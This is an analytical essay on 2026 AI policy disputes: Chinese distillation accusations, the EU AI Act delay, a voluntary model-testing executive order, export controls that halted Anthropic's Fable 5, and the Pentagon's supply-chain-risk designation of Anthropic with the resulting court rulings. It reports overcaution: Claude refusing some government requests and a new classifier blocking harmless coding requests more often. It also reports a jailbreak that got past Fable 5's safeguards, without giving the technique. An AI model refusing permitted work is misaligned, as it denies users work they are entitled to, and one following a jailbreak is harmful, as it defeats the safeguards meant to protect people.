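The US government backed the companies in stages. In April, the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets, Axios reported in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander," according to Lawfare. In talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. A US official told Reuters that they said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no firm commitments, according to NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*. The two replies are compatible because Beijing can accept that distillation is common and still deny that it is theft.

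The fullest official accusation is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which the NSA, CISA and FBI published in September. It names six Chinese companies, says the Chinese government was probably aware of their activity, and calls distillation the "critical core" of their AI development. It also lists the American models each company supposedly copied and the skills the company wanted. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) describes the warning signs the agencies gave developers, such as accounts active around the clock and groups of accounts that behave alike.

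The advisory gives enough detail to help a developer defend itself, but little that would let the public check the accusation. For DeepSeek and Moonshot, it supplies no account records, sample exchanges or comparisons between the models' answers. It says the six companies took "billions of tokens," which could mean a few billion, a small amount by Lambert's standard, or several hundred billion, a large one. It also says that DeepSeek copied GPT-5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025, and DeepSeek had released R1 in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the advisory does not say so.

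Secrecy may explain some of these gaps, since agencies protect their sources and companies protect their customers' data. Because of it, readers also can't tell whether the agencies confirmed the companies' allegations independently or only repeated them. If they only repeated them, the advisory adds nothing to what Anthropic and OpenAI had already said.

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation of American models had spread from academic experiments into industry. In one 2024 paper, researchers in Shanghai described using about 5,000 answers from an OpenAI model to help train one of Alibaba's. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* reports that some Chinese researchers have developed techniques to hide signs of copying, and that some have ties to the military. These sources document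 distillation well, but they do not establish that it happened on the scale the agencies allege or how much the six companies gained from it.

Anthropic could provide better evidence by letting CAISI examine its logs in confidence and report how many of the accounts it could link to each company. To estimate how much the exchanges helped those companies, CAISI could train two copies of a small open model, one with a sample of the exchanges and one without, and compare the results. The experiment would be imperfect, but it would test the claim that matters most for policy, that distillation explains much of China's progress. If it explains most of that progress, better account security might protect the American lead at lower cost than a broad chip ban. If it explains little, Chinese models could remain close behind even if the United States stopped all distillation.

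### Europe's delay

In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked the European Union for a two-year pause in the main obligations of its AI Act, which regulates AI according to risk. They said unclear and overlapping rules were endangering Europe's ability to compete. The European Commission initially refused, but in November it proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit.

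Part of the companies' case was easy to verify. The act lets developers show compliance by following technical standards, and the European standards bodies had not finished them. Several governments had also failed to name the authorities that would enforce the rules. Companies could not follow unfinished standards, so it was reasonable to delay the rules until the standards were ready, whatever the effect on competition with America or China.

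The broader claim, that the rules would make Europe fall behind, got much less scrutiny. The Commission published its proposal with a staff paper instead of a full impact assessment, which would have compared the costs and benefits of several options. It did not have to show how much investment a delay of a given length would attract, or what people would lose in the meantime if a faulty system turned them down for a job.

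In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on fixed dates. The rules for most high-risk systems moved from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, and those for AI built into products such as machinery and medical devices moved to August 2, 2028. Fixed dates give companies certainty, but they tie the delay less closely to the readiness of the standards, the one part of the case for delay that officials could check. The delay will last until those dates even if the standards are ready sooner. The negotiators did not change the timetable for general-purpose models, although the companies had wanted a pause there too. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for these models, which cover frontier AI, since August 2, 2026.

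## How well governments have judged the national interest

The European Commission delayed its rules without assessing the benefits and drawbacks of the delay, so officials can treat a company's claim carelessly even when they have time to test it. Governments also make their own claims about foreign threats, often based on secret evidence that the public cannot check. The American "missile gap" of the late 1950s is a good first case because both the secret estimates and the actual number of Soviet missiles are now public.

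### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, on a rocket designed as an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which can carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. A month later, an expert panel told President Dwight Eisenhower that by 1959 Soviet missiles might be able to destroy America's bombers on the ground. In August 1958 US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 ICBMs in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. These were estimates of what Soviet industry could build, but many politicians and journalists took such numbers as forecasts of what it would build.

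Some of the people who spread the alarm stood to gain from it. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles, tended to give the highest estimates of Soviet strength, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave lower ones. Thomas Lanphier was an executive at Convair, which built the Atlas missile. He passed alarming figures to his former boss, Senator Stuart Symington, who accused the administration of complacency. John F. Kennedy made the missile gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, added to the alarm by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages.

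Eisenhower doubted that there was a missile gap in the Soviet Union's favor. American U-2 spy planes had found little sign of deployed Soviet missiles, but they had photographed only part of the country, and he did not want to reveal the secret flights to answer his critics. From August 1960, Corona satellites photographed much more of it. In September 1961, US intelligence agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet ICBM launchers. The true number was about four, and the United States already had dozens.

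This was threat inflation, which means presenting a foreign danger as greater than the available evidence supports. Officials and a contractor inflated the threat together, so asking whether to trust governments or companies would not have helped a voter in 1960. The correction came from satellites that no company would have flown for its own purposes, and from agencies willing to abandon their earlier figures. It came too late to affect the election and did not undo the build-up. The Kennedy administration went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

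By 1961, US officials could use satellite photographs to check claims about Soviet missiles, but satellites can't photograph AI models. CAISI can test the models that Chinese companies release, but it can't see what they keep in their laboratories or what Beijing plans to do with them. Officials who claim that China is secretly ahead, or secretly racing, are closer to the position of officials in 1958, who had to estimate Soviet missile strength without those photographs.

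### An order withdrawn and then signed

In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organisations. The White House responded by drafting an executive order on AI and cybersecurity that invited developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days before release. According to CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*, the NSA would have run classified evaluations of the models. The scheme was voluntary, and the draft expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that Anthropic and OpenAI supported the scheme, while other companies pushed for a 14-day window.

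On May 21, Trump called off the signing of an executive order on AI a few hours before the ceremony. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to put that lead at risk (Binkley, 2026, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*).

Accounts of who persuaded Trump not to sign the order are less certain, because most come from anonymous officials. Politico reported that David Sacks, who had stepped down as the White House's AI adviser in March, telephoned Trump that morning without telling the staff. Sacks had earlier signalled that he could accept the order, but he reportedly now warned that a later administration might make the reviews compulsory, and that the reviews would slow American developers in the race with China. The Washington Post reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had also called Trump and helped to change his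 mind. Musk wrote that this was false and that Trump "only spoke to me after declining to sign". Meta likewise said that Zuckerberg spoke to Trump only afterwards, according to The Straits Times' *Who killed Trump’s AI order?*.

Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) places all three conversations between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. The denials could still be true if Trump had already decided when he spoke to Musk and Zuckerberg. The evidence for Sacks's part is stronger because several outlets describe it similarly, but they may have relied on the same few officials.

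Even if Sacks was the only caller, a private conversation undid a text that several departments had negotiated for weeks. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) argue that the administration had no reliable process for settling such disagreements. They accept that a 90-day window would be a real burden on participating developers, but think the security gained would justify it. They also predicted that without an orderly procedure, the government would improvise in the next emergency and overreach.

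On June 2 Trump signed an order that Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, called "nearly identical" to a leaked draft. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, identifies two notable changes. The signed order cut the window from 90 days to 30 and added the commerce secretary to the officials to be consulted. Sean Cooksey, a BGR director and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, thought Sacks had won on timing but lost overall.

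The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), counts the 30 days back from the day a developer plans to release a model to "other trusted partners", though news reports often described them as a wait before public release. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* notes that the order sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model to themselves. The order also gives no criteria for choosing partners, so large companies with good access to the White House could gain both early use of the best models and a say in who else gets them.

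Competition with China can justify part of this change. If the American lead was eight months, as CAISI estimated, a developer that used the full 90 days would have given up more than a third of it, and one that used 30 days about an eighth. But any developer could have declined, and Anthropic was already holding Mythos back voluntarily. The order was stopped in May because of a claim about the national interest that nobody had to prove. Trump cited no estimate of how much of its lead the United States would lose under the draft.

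### Eighteen days of export controls

Ten days after Trump signed the voluntary order, his administration forced Anthropic to halt the release of Fable 5, a version of the Mythos model with strong safeguards for general use that had launched on June 9. Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way around its safeguards, and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on June 11 during a call with the White House about something else, and that officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials.

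The next afternoon, according to a source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down and offered no details of the threat. Then, at about 5:20 p.m., a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without approval, even inside the United States. Because the company could not check its users' nationality, it shut both models down for everyone that night.

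The government's stated reason was national security, but Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specifics. Anthropic understood that the government was concerned about a jailbreak, which Anthropic called narrow. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in statute and "grounded in technical facts".

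On June 26 Lutnick let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 he lifted the controls on both models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that his letter, seen by Reuters, recorded Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls if Anthropic fell short or circumstances changed. Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

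The official explanation for the shutdown, one of several, is that Fable 5 was dangerous and Anthropic would not act. According to Fortune (2026), Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that he refused. An official told Axios that the government had spent hours on Friday trying to persuade the company. Anthropic describes a sudden ultimatum but agrees that it argued against a withdrawal, so the two accounts differ more on timing and tone than on substance.

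The evidence that the jailbreak was dangerous is weak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that eight other models, including a small Anthropic model and a Chinese one, could all produce the one attack demonstration in Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation, thought the government's response was far out of proportion. Anthropic chose both the tests and Moussouris, but any official with access to the other models could repeat the tests in an afternoon. Amazon's warning was probably sincere, because Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose from a shutdown. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about every company's frontier models, but the controls covered only Anthropic's.

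Others think the jailbreak was only the trigger. The Washington Post reported that the NSA had been pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out, because Anthropic had widened access to Mythos, including to a South Korean telecom company that officials suspected of links to China. Wired identified the company as SK Telecom, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*. SK Telecom said there was no basis for linking it with China, and a source close to Anthropic said Anthropic promptly cut off the carrier's access when asked.

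A less flattering explanation is that officials were punishing Anthropic, which the Pentagon had already blacklisted. Kahn noted in May that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable as Mythos but had not faced the same scrutiny when OpenAI gave more partners access. However, Sobhan reports that OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners in late June at the government's request. Based on these reports, officials most likely already distrusted Anthropic's handling of Mythos and took Amazon's finding as confirmation. If so, their concern was sincere, but they did not carefully judge the jailbreak itself.

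The controls also hurt other national aims. The administration wants the world to use American models, but some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to build its own AI. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter stood "on very shaky legal ground", since Congress had not designed the powers behind it for publicly available AI systems. The order of June 2 gave Anthropic no protection. Under its disclaimer, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing, but Lutnick was using export law. Sacks had feared that voluntary review would turn into licensing, and the administration came close to licensing through export controls instead.

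### Officials with something to gain

Federal law makes it a crime for officials to take part in decisions that affect their own finances. Whoever appointed an official can waive the ban in writing after finding the interest too small to be likely to affect the official's work. Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised Trump part-time, received two waivers in 2025, one for cryptocurrency and one for AI. The White House said he had sold most of the relevant assets. That November the New York Times counted 708 technology investments he still held, 449 of them in companies with some tie to AI. Sacks denied any conflict.

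The legal test is whether the interest is large enough to matter, which is difficult to judge for shares in start-ups. A small stake can become a large one if policy favours the industry, and Sacks worked on that policy. He was hostile to regulation long before he took the job, so money may not explain his views. But his financial interest means that anyone who discounts Huang's advice on chips should discount Sacks's in the same way.

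President Trump's family also had a financial interest in dealings with the United Arab Emirates. In May 2025 MGX, the Abu Dhabi fund that owns part of OpenAI, agreed to use a digital currency issued by the Trump family's crypto company for a $2 billion investment. About two weeks later, the administration agreed to let the Emirates buy large numbers of advanced AI chips. The New York Times found no evidence that one deal was payment for the other, and the White House denied any connection. There are reasonable arguments for selling chips to an ally, but the public cannot tell how much they influenced the decision.

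Under Biden, the best-known ties involved salaries and careers. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was investing in AI companies while he chaired a federal commission on AI that in 2021 urged Congress to raise AI research spending to $32 billion a year. Politico reported in 2022 that more than a dozen people in the White House science office had links to Schmidt, and that his foundation had indirectly paid two of them. After Biden left office, Elizabeth Kelly, who had run the body now called CAISI, and Tarun Chhabra, who had worked on chip controls at the White House, took jobs at Anthropic. The Biden administration also granted ethics waivers, but the best-known ones let officials deal with former employers such as unions and did not involve AI.

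Kelly and Chhabra may have joined Anthropic because they already agreed with it. But an official who hopes to work at an AI lab has a reason not to offend it, and officials don't have to disclose that hope on any ethics form. Sacks's conflict of interest was easier for outsiders to judge than most, because the waivers were public and reporters could count his holdings.

A government could avoid these ties by hiring only people with no connection to the industry, but it would lose most of the people who understand frontier AI. Such a rule would have excluded Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, who came from Scale AI, and Sriram Krishnan, another adviser, who came from Andreessen Horowitz. The remaining officials would have no stake in the industry, but they would have to ask the companies what their models can do.

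### What officials can find out for themselves

American officials relied heavily on companies in both June decisions. Anthropic says the government helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had told officials the release date several times and they had not objected. Yet officials learned of the jailbreak from Amazon.

CAISI can test models well, as its work on DeepSeek showed, but it is small. Its predecessor had about $10 million to spend in 2024, whereas Britain started its institute with £100 million. Kahn adds that CAISI's experts may lack access to classified information or the intelligence agencies' skill in advanced hacking. Frazier and Rozenshtein doubt that it could review every model waiting in a 90-day window, noting that developers released six models in a recent three-month period.

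Different agencies also hold the relevant skills and legal powers. The NSA understands hacking, Commerce controls exports, and Bessent's Treasury led the response to Mythos because it feared for the banks. An industry source asked Axios what expertise the Treasury had in the subject. The June order made the NSA director responsible for deciding which models are dangerous enough for the order to cover. The NSA is competent to decide this, but the tests are classified, so outsiders can't check whether it treats companies alike.

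Enforcement is even thinner abroad. For years, one American export control officer in Singapore covered all of Southeast Asia, through which investigators suspect Megaspeed and others of smuggling chips. The Commerce Department has to rely largely on Nvidia and its customers to find out where Nvidia's products have gone.

Officials' ability to test models has improved. A former federal official told CyberScoop that earlier evaluations had involved "a lot of hand holding" by the companies, which explained what they expected a model to do. The draft order reflected a belief that agencies could now examine a model themselves. They are still not fully independent, because Anthropic committed after the shutdown to give the government computing power for testing and to assign its engineers to work beside the evaluators. This will help officials learn more, though some of that knowledge will come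 from the company they are checking.

Officials sometimes rely on companies even to draft policy. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) cites reports that Zuckerberg proposed the AI accord Trump reached with developers in the autumn, and then drafted it. Microsoft and Amazon attended the event but did not sign the accord. A company's draft may be good, and officials can amend it, but the company chooses which questions to leave out, and a department without its own experts may not notice the omissions.

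### China, where companies cannot refuse

If company resistance were the only reason governments judged the national interest badly, China's government should judge it better, because it can more easily overrule companies. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, publicly accused financial regulators of stifling innovation. His payments company, Ant Group, was about to sell shares worth at least $34 billion, in what would have been the largest initial public offering in history. Regulators summoned him, and the Shanghai exchange suspended the sale two days before trading was due to start. Ma disappeared from public view for almost three months. In April 2021 the competition authority fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion, for abusing its market position, and in 2023 regulators fined Ant about $1 billion.

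Chinese regulators had a serious case against Ant and Alibaba. Ant arranged an enormous volume of consumer loans but kept only about 2% of them on its own books, so banks would have borne most of the losses if borrowers had stopped paying. Alibaba had forced merchants to sell only on its site. An American regulator trying to act on both problems might have spent years in court.

But the campaign spread to private tutoring, video games and other industries, and investors fled. Alibaba lost more than two-thirds of its market value in two years. From 2022 Beijing began promising to support technology companies, and in February 2025 Xi Jinping invited Ma to a televised meeting with business leaders. By then Alibaba was one of the country's most important AI developers. No one can know how much further Chinese AI would have come without the crackdown. But Beijing evidently concluded that the crackdown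 had gone too far, and no court, newspaper or opposition party had been free to say so earlier.

China's government used the same authority over AI companies in 2026. It kept them from buying most of the H200 chips that Washington had approved for them. It also reviewed Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI agent developer that Chinese engineers had founded and moved to Singapore, and in April ordered the parties to undo the deal. Both decisions may serve China. Fewer American chips mean more orders for Huawei, and blocking the sale discourages other founders from taking their work abroad. But DeepSeek and its competitors have less computing power for training in the meantime, and founders may leave China earlier, before they have built anything valuable.

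Chinese officials therefore face the same uncertainty as American ones about whether dependence on foreign chips is worse than a delay. Their power over companies lets them carry out decisions quickly, whether or not the decisions are right. It may also make their information worse, because executives who remember what happened to Ma may hesitate to tell a regulator that a policy is failing. By contrast, Anthropic published its objections to Lutnick's directive the day it arrived and had its models back in less than three weeks.

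### Learning or drifting

A government that changes its mind may be responding competently to new evidence. The intelligence agencies were right to drop their missile estimates in 1961, and people who want officials to follow the evidence must accept that they will sometimes reverse themselves. The Trump administration came to office scornful of AI safety rules and began testing models in earnest after it saw what Mythos could do. It looks like the administration learned, as OpenAI seems to have done when it changed its position on the California bills. A defender could say the same of a president who shortened a testing window after hearing that 90 days was too long.

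The administration's record was "ad hoc, transactional policymaking," according to Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under George W. Bush and was quoted in CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*. He objected that the bureau that stopped Fable 5 was also approving sales of powerful chips to China in return for a share of the revenue. He thought Biden's proposed AI rules were flawed and too complex, but at least predictable for companies.

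Officials who have learned something can usually say what it was, and will then treat similar cases the same way. The missile estimates meet both tests, because the agencies had new photographs and applied them to the whole Soviet force. The Fable 5 decision meets them in part. Anthropic built a new safeguard while the ban was in force, and says that CAISI tested it and found it strong. The request to OpenAI over GPT-5.6 suggests that officials had begun to apply a common standard, although they had not published one. Sam Altman complied but wrote that the process was not quite "optimal".

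The executive order reflects worse judgment of the national interest. Between May 21 and June 2, the American lead over China did not change, and most of the order's text stayed the same. If the president saw evidence that 30 days was safe for the lead and 90 was not, it has never been made public.

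## What happens when a company refuses the government

Trump's June order on model testing was voluntary, so a developer could decline to take part without penalty. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon in February, the government blacklisted it. The company sued in two courts, winning in one and losing in the other.

### From contract to blacklist

Judge Rita Lin sets out the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Pentagon officials vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. Its July 2025 contract was to run for two years. Anthropic's terms let military customers use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans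 or lethal autonomous warfare. In Pentagon records, officials did not treat these exclusions as a security risk until March 2026.

In the autumn of 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, and the Pentagon demanded a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two. From December, Amodei and Emil Michael exchanged draft clauses by email, and the tone stayed respectful. Amodei wrote that Anthropic based its objections on its knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that it was not second-guessing how the military operates. He offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

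Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", said that other vendors had never raised them, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Lin later observed that using the act would have implied Anthropic was essential to national security, not a threat to it.

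Amodei refused publicly on February 26. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, though he gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. xAI signed one too. In a staff memo that later leaked, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater".

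Michael wrote the formal justification afterwards, on March 2, while he was still negotiating with Anthropic. In the four-page memo, he warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Hegseth signed two designations the next day. On March 4, the day the notices reached Anthropic, Michael wrote to Amodei in an email about the latest draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

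The memo was wrong about what Anthropic could do. Once a Claude model is running on Pentagon systems, Anthropic can't alter it, shut it down or see what users ask it, and the Pentagon tests each new model before using it. The government offered no evidence against this and then argued instead that Anthropic might secretly build limits into a future model and that testing would miss them.

### Two laws and two courts

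Congress passed the older of the two laws, section 3252 of Title 10, in 2010, when it feared that foreign suppliers might plant malicious code in military systems. The newer one is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The table draws on Lin's order, National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* (2026) and Hickey's *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (2026).

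| | Section 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously introduce unwanted functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Purchases it covers | The Pentagon's national security systems | Federal purchasing in general |
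| Where a company can challenge it | A federal district court | The federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit), within 60 days of notice |

Anthropic therefore filed two cases on March 9. The California court heard the challenges to the section 3252 designation, Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit heard only the challenge to the designation under the 2018 act, and it was not reviewing the California court's decisions.

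On March 26, Judge Lin suspended all the measures challenged before her. Two weeks later, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during a war.

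### Judge Lin on retaliation

Lin gave her final ruling on August 27. To prove that the government retaliated against speech, a company must show that the Constitution protects what it said, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have responded the same way without the speech.

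Lin found that Anthropic had proved all three points. In his announcement, Hegseth attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years, and nobody in the government had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public.

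The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin answered that, by the government's account, Anthropic might secretly alter its models regardless of what the contract allowed. If so, accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have removed the risk, and the refusal alone could not explain the designation.

Some of this evidence is weaker than Lin suggests. Amodei refused the terms and criticised them in the same statement, so we can't tell from the timing whether the refusal or the criticism provoked Hegseth. The two quiet years are also weak evidence, because the Pentagon did not demand the new term until the autumn of 2025. The memo's complaint about the press is much better evidence, since a supplier's interviews don't affect how its software works.

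Lin also found that Anthropic did not fit section 3252. The law concerns covert acts by an adversary, and Anthropic had stated its limits openly. She wrote that a vendor does not become a potential adversary whenever it "stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms". Hegseth had also skipped required steps. He had to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, but he sent six identical notices that discussed none. Pentagon rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but this one came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract.

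The government conceded that no law authorised Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic. Judge Lin struck down that ban and the section 3252 designation, and stopped agencies from carrying out Trump's order. Anthropic lost its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and Lin left the Pentagon free to stop buying from the company by lawful means.

### The appeals court on conduct and motive

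On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 act by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

Katsas read "manipulate" broadly, as "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, so on this reading it manipulates Claude. The court held that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Katsas accepted that the company acted with "noble intentions", but these made no legal difference.

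He then asked whether the Pentagon's fear was reasonable. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, his evidence was that built-in restrictions had stopped Claude from doing tasks government users requested, and that there had been a dispute over whether Anthropic's contract allowed an overseas military operation. Because Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage".

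The incidents look minor in Lin's account. Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, but the agency was using the commercial version, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. The dispute over the operation began when an Anthropic executive, talking to a software vendor, questioned Claude's use in it. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), press reports that Anthropic put on the record identify the operation as the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection, and nobody tried to stop the use. But Katsas needed to find only that the Pentagon had reasonable grounds to fear Claude would fail in combat, not that it had already failed.

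He also accepted that the Pentagon could make a "clean break" instead of reviewing Claude's uses system by system. Anthropic complained that it had no chance to respond before the designation. The majority replied that the Pentagon had to act quickly and that Anthropic could object afterwards. Anthropic did object, and the Pentagon reaffirmed its decision in June. Katsas found no causal link between Anthropic's speech and the designation, and concluded that the contract term was the reason. He noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without reprisal and that the Pentagon had kept negotiating after Amodei published his criticisms.

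He ended by warning that a constrained model might shut down during an operation and that an unconstrained one might pick the wrong people to kill. He left it to the president and the secretary of war to weigh these dangers.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "otherwise manipulate" in light of the preceding words, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and concluded that it covers only subversive or deceptive acts. Openly enforcing restrictions that a company has disclosed to the buyer is neither subversive nor deceptive. On the majority's view, she wrote, a contractor must agree to "the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". National Law Review gives the ordinary example of a software provider that can cut off customers who don't pay. That provider could also "deny" the government access to its product, and so count as a supply chain risk.

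Henderson's reading fits the sentence better, because if "manipulate" simply means "control", Congress had little reason to mention sabotage or malice. Katsas can answer that Congress modeled the 2018 law on the 2010 law but changed "an adversary" to "any person" and "subvert" to "manipulate".

### Where the two rulings agree and conflict

The rulings do not conflict over what the two laws mean. Katsas had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusion that section 3252 requires a hostile motive, because he was applying a different law that, in his view, does not require one.

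Lin and Katsas also seem to differ on whether Anthropic can enforce its limits on the Pentagon. Lin wrote that it has no technical means of doing so, while Katsas wrote that it can do so through training. Both can be right, because Anthropic can't change a model the Pentagon is already using but can train the next one differently. Whether that ability is dangerous depends on how much the Pentagon's tests would catch. Lin noted that the government had offered no evidence that the tests would fail.

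The rulings conflict on speech. Lin found retaliation in the section 3252 designation as well as in the wider bans, and Hegseth signed that designation on the same day as the one Katsas upheld. It is therefore hard to reconcile the rulings by supposing that the Pentagon excluded Claude over the contract and that the government added only the wider bans as punishment.

The two courts read evidence like Michael's March 4 email differently. Lin reasoned that an official who expects to sign a contract with a company can't really believe it will sabotage his weapons. Katsas reasoned that a department can't be punishing criticism if it keeps negotiating with its critic. If both are right, the designation was most likely meant to make Anthropic accept the contract term, which is close to the use of the law that Henderson warned about.

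For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it. Other agencies may use Claude, and contractors may use it in the rest of their business. The line between a contractor's Pentagon work and its other business is unclear, since its payroll software might run on Claude and serve both.

### The request for a rehearing

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the panel had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that could reach every government contractor, and had overlooked plain evidence of retaliation, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. An August ruling by the same court gives Anthropic some support on procedure. As Lin notes, the court held that the Pentagon should have given Hesai, a Chinese company, notice and a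 chance to respond before labelling it a Chinese military company.

Foretek (2026) reports in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* that former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and Catholic theologians support a rehearing. They argued that Anthropic's position strengthens America's lead in AI and agrees with Catholic teaching. Earlier in the case, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief for Anthropic in their personal capacities, although their employers stood to gain from Anthropic's exclusion. Rozenshtein, who doubts that the designation was legal, also filed a brief for Anthropic.

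The government asked the court on November 18 to refuse, saying that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026). That is hard to reconcile with Henderson's point that the ruling could apply to any contractor whose terms the Pentagon dislikes. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump and the government's main outside supporter, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a vendor able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk to operations even if it intends no sabotage. The institute has also cited Anthropic's warnings about the dangers of frontier AI, which is fair, because a company that describes its product as a possible threat to the world should expect officials to want control of it.

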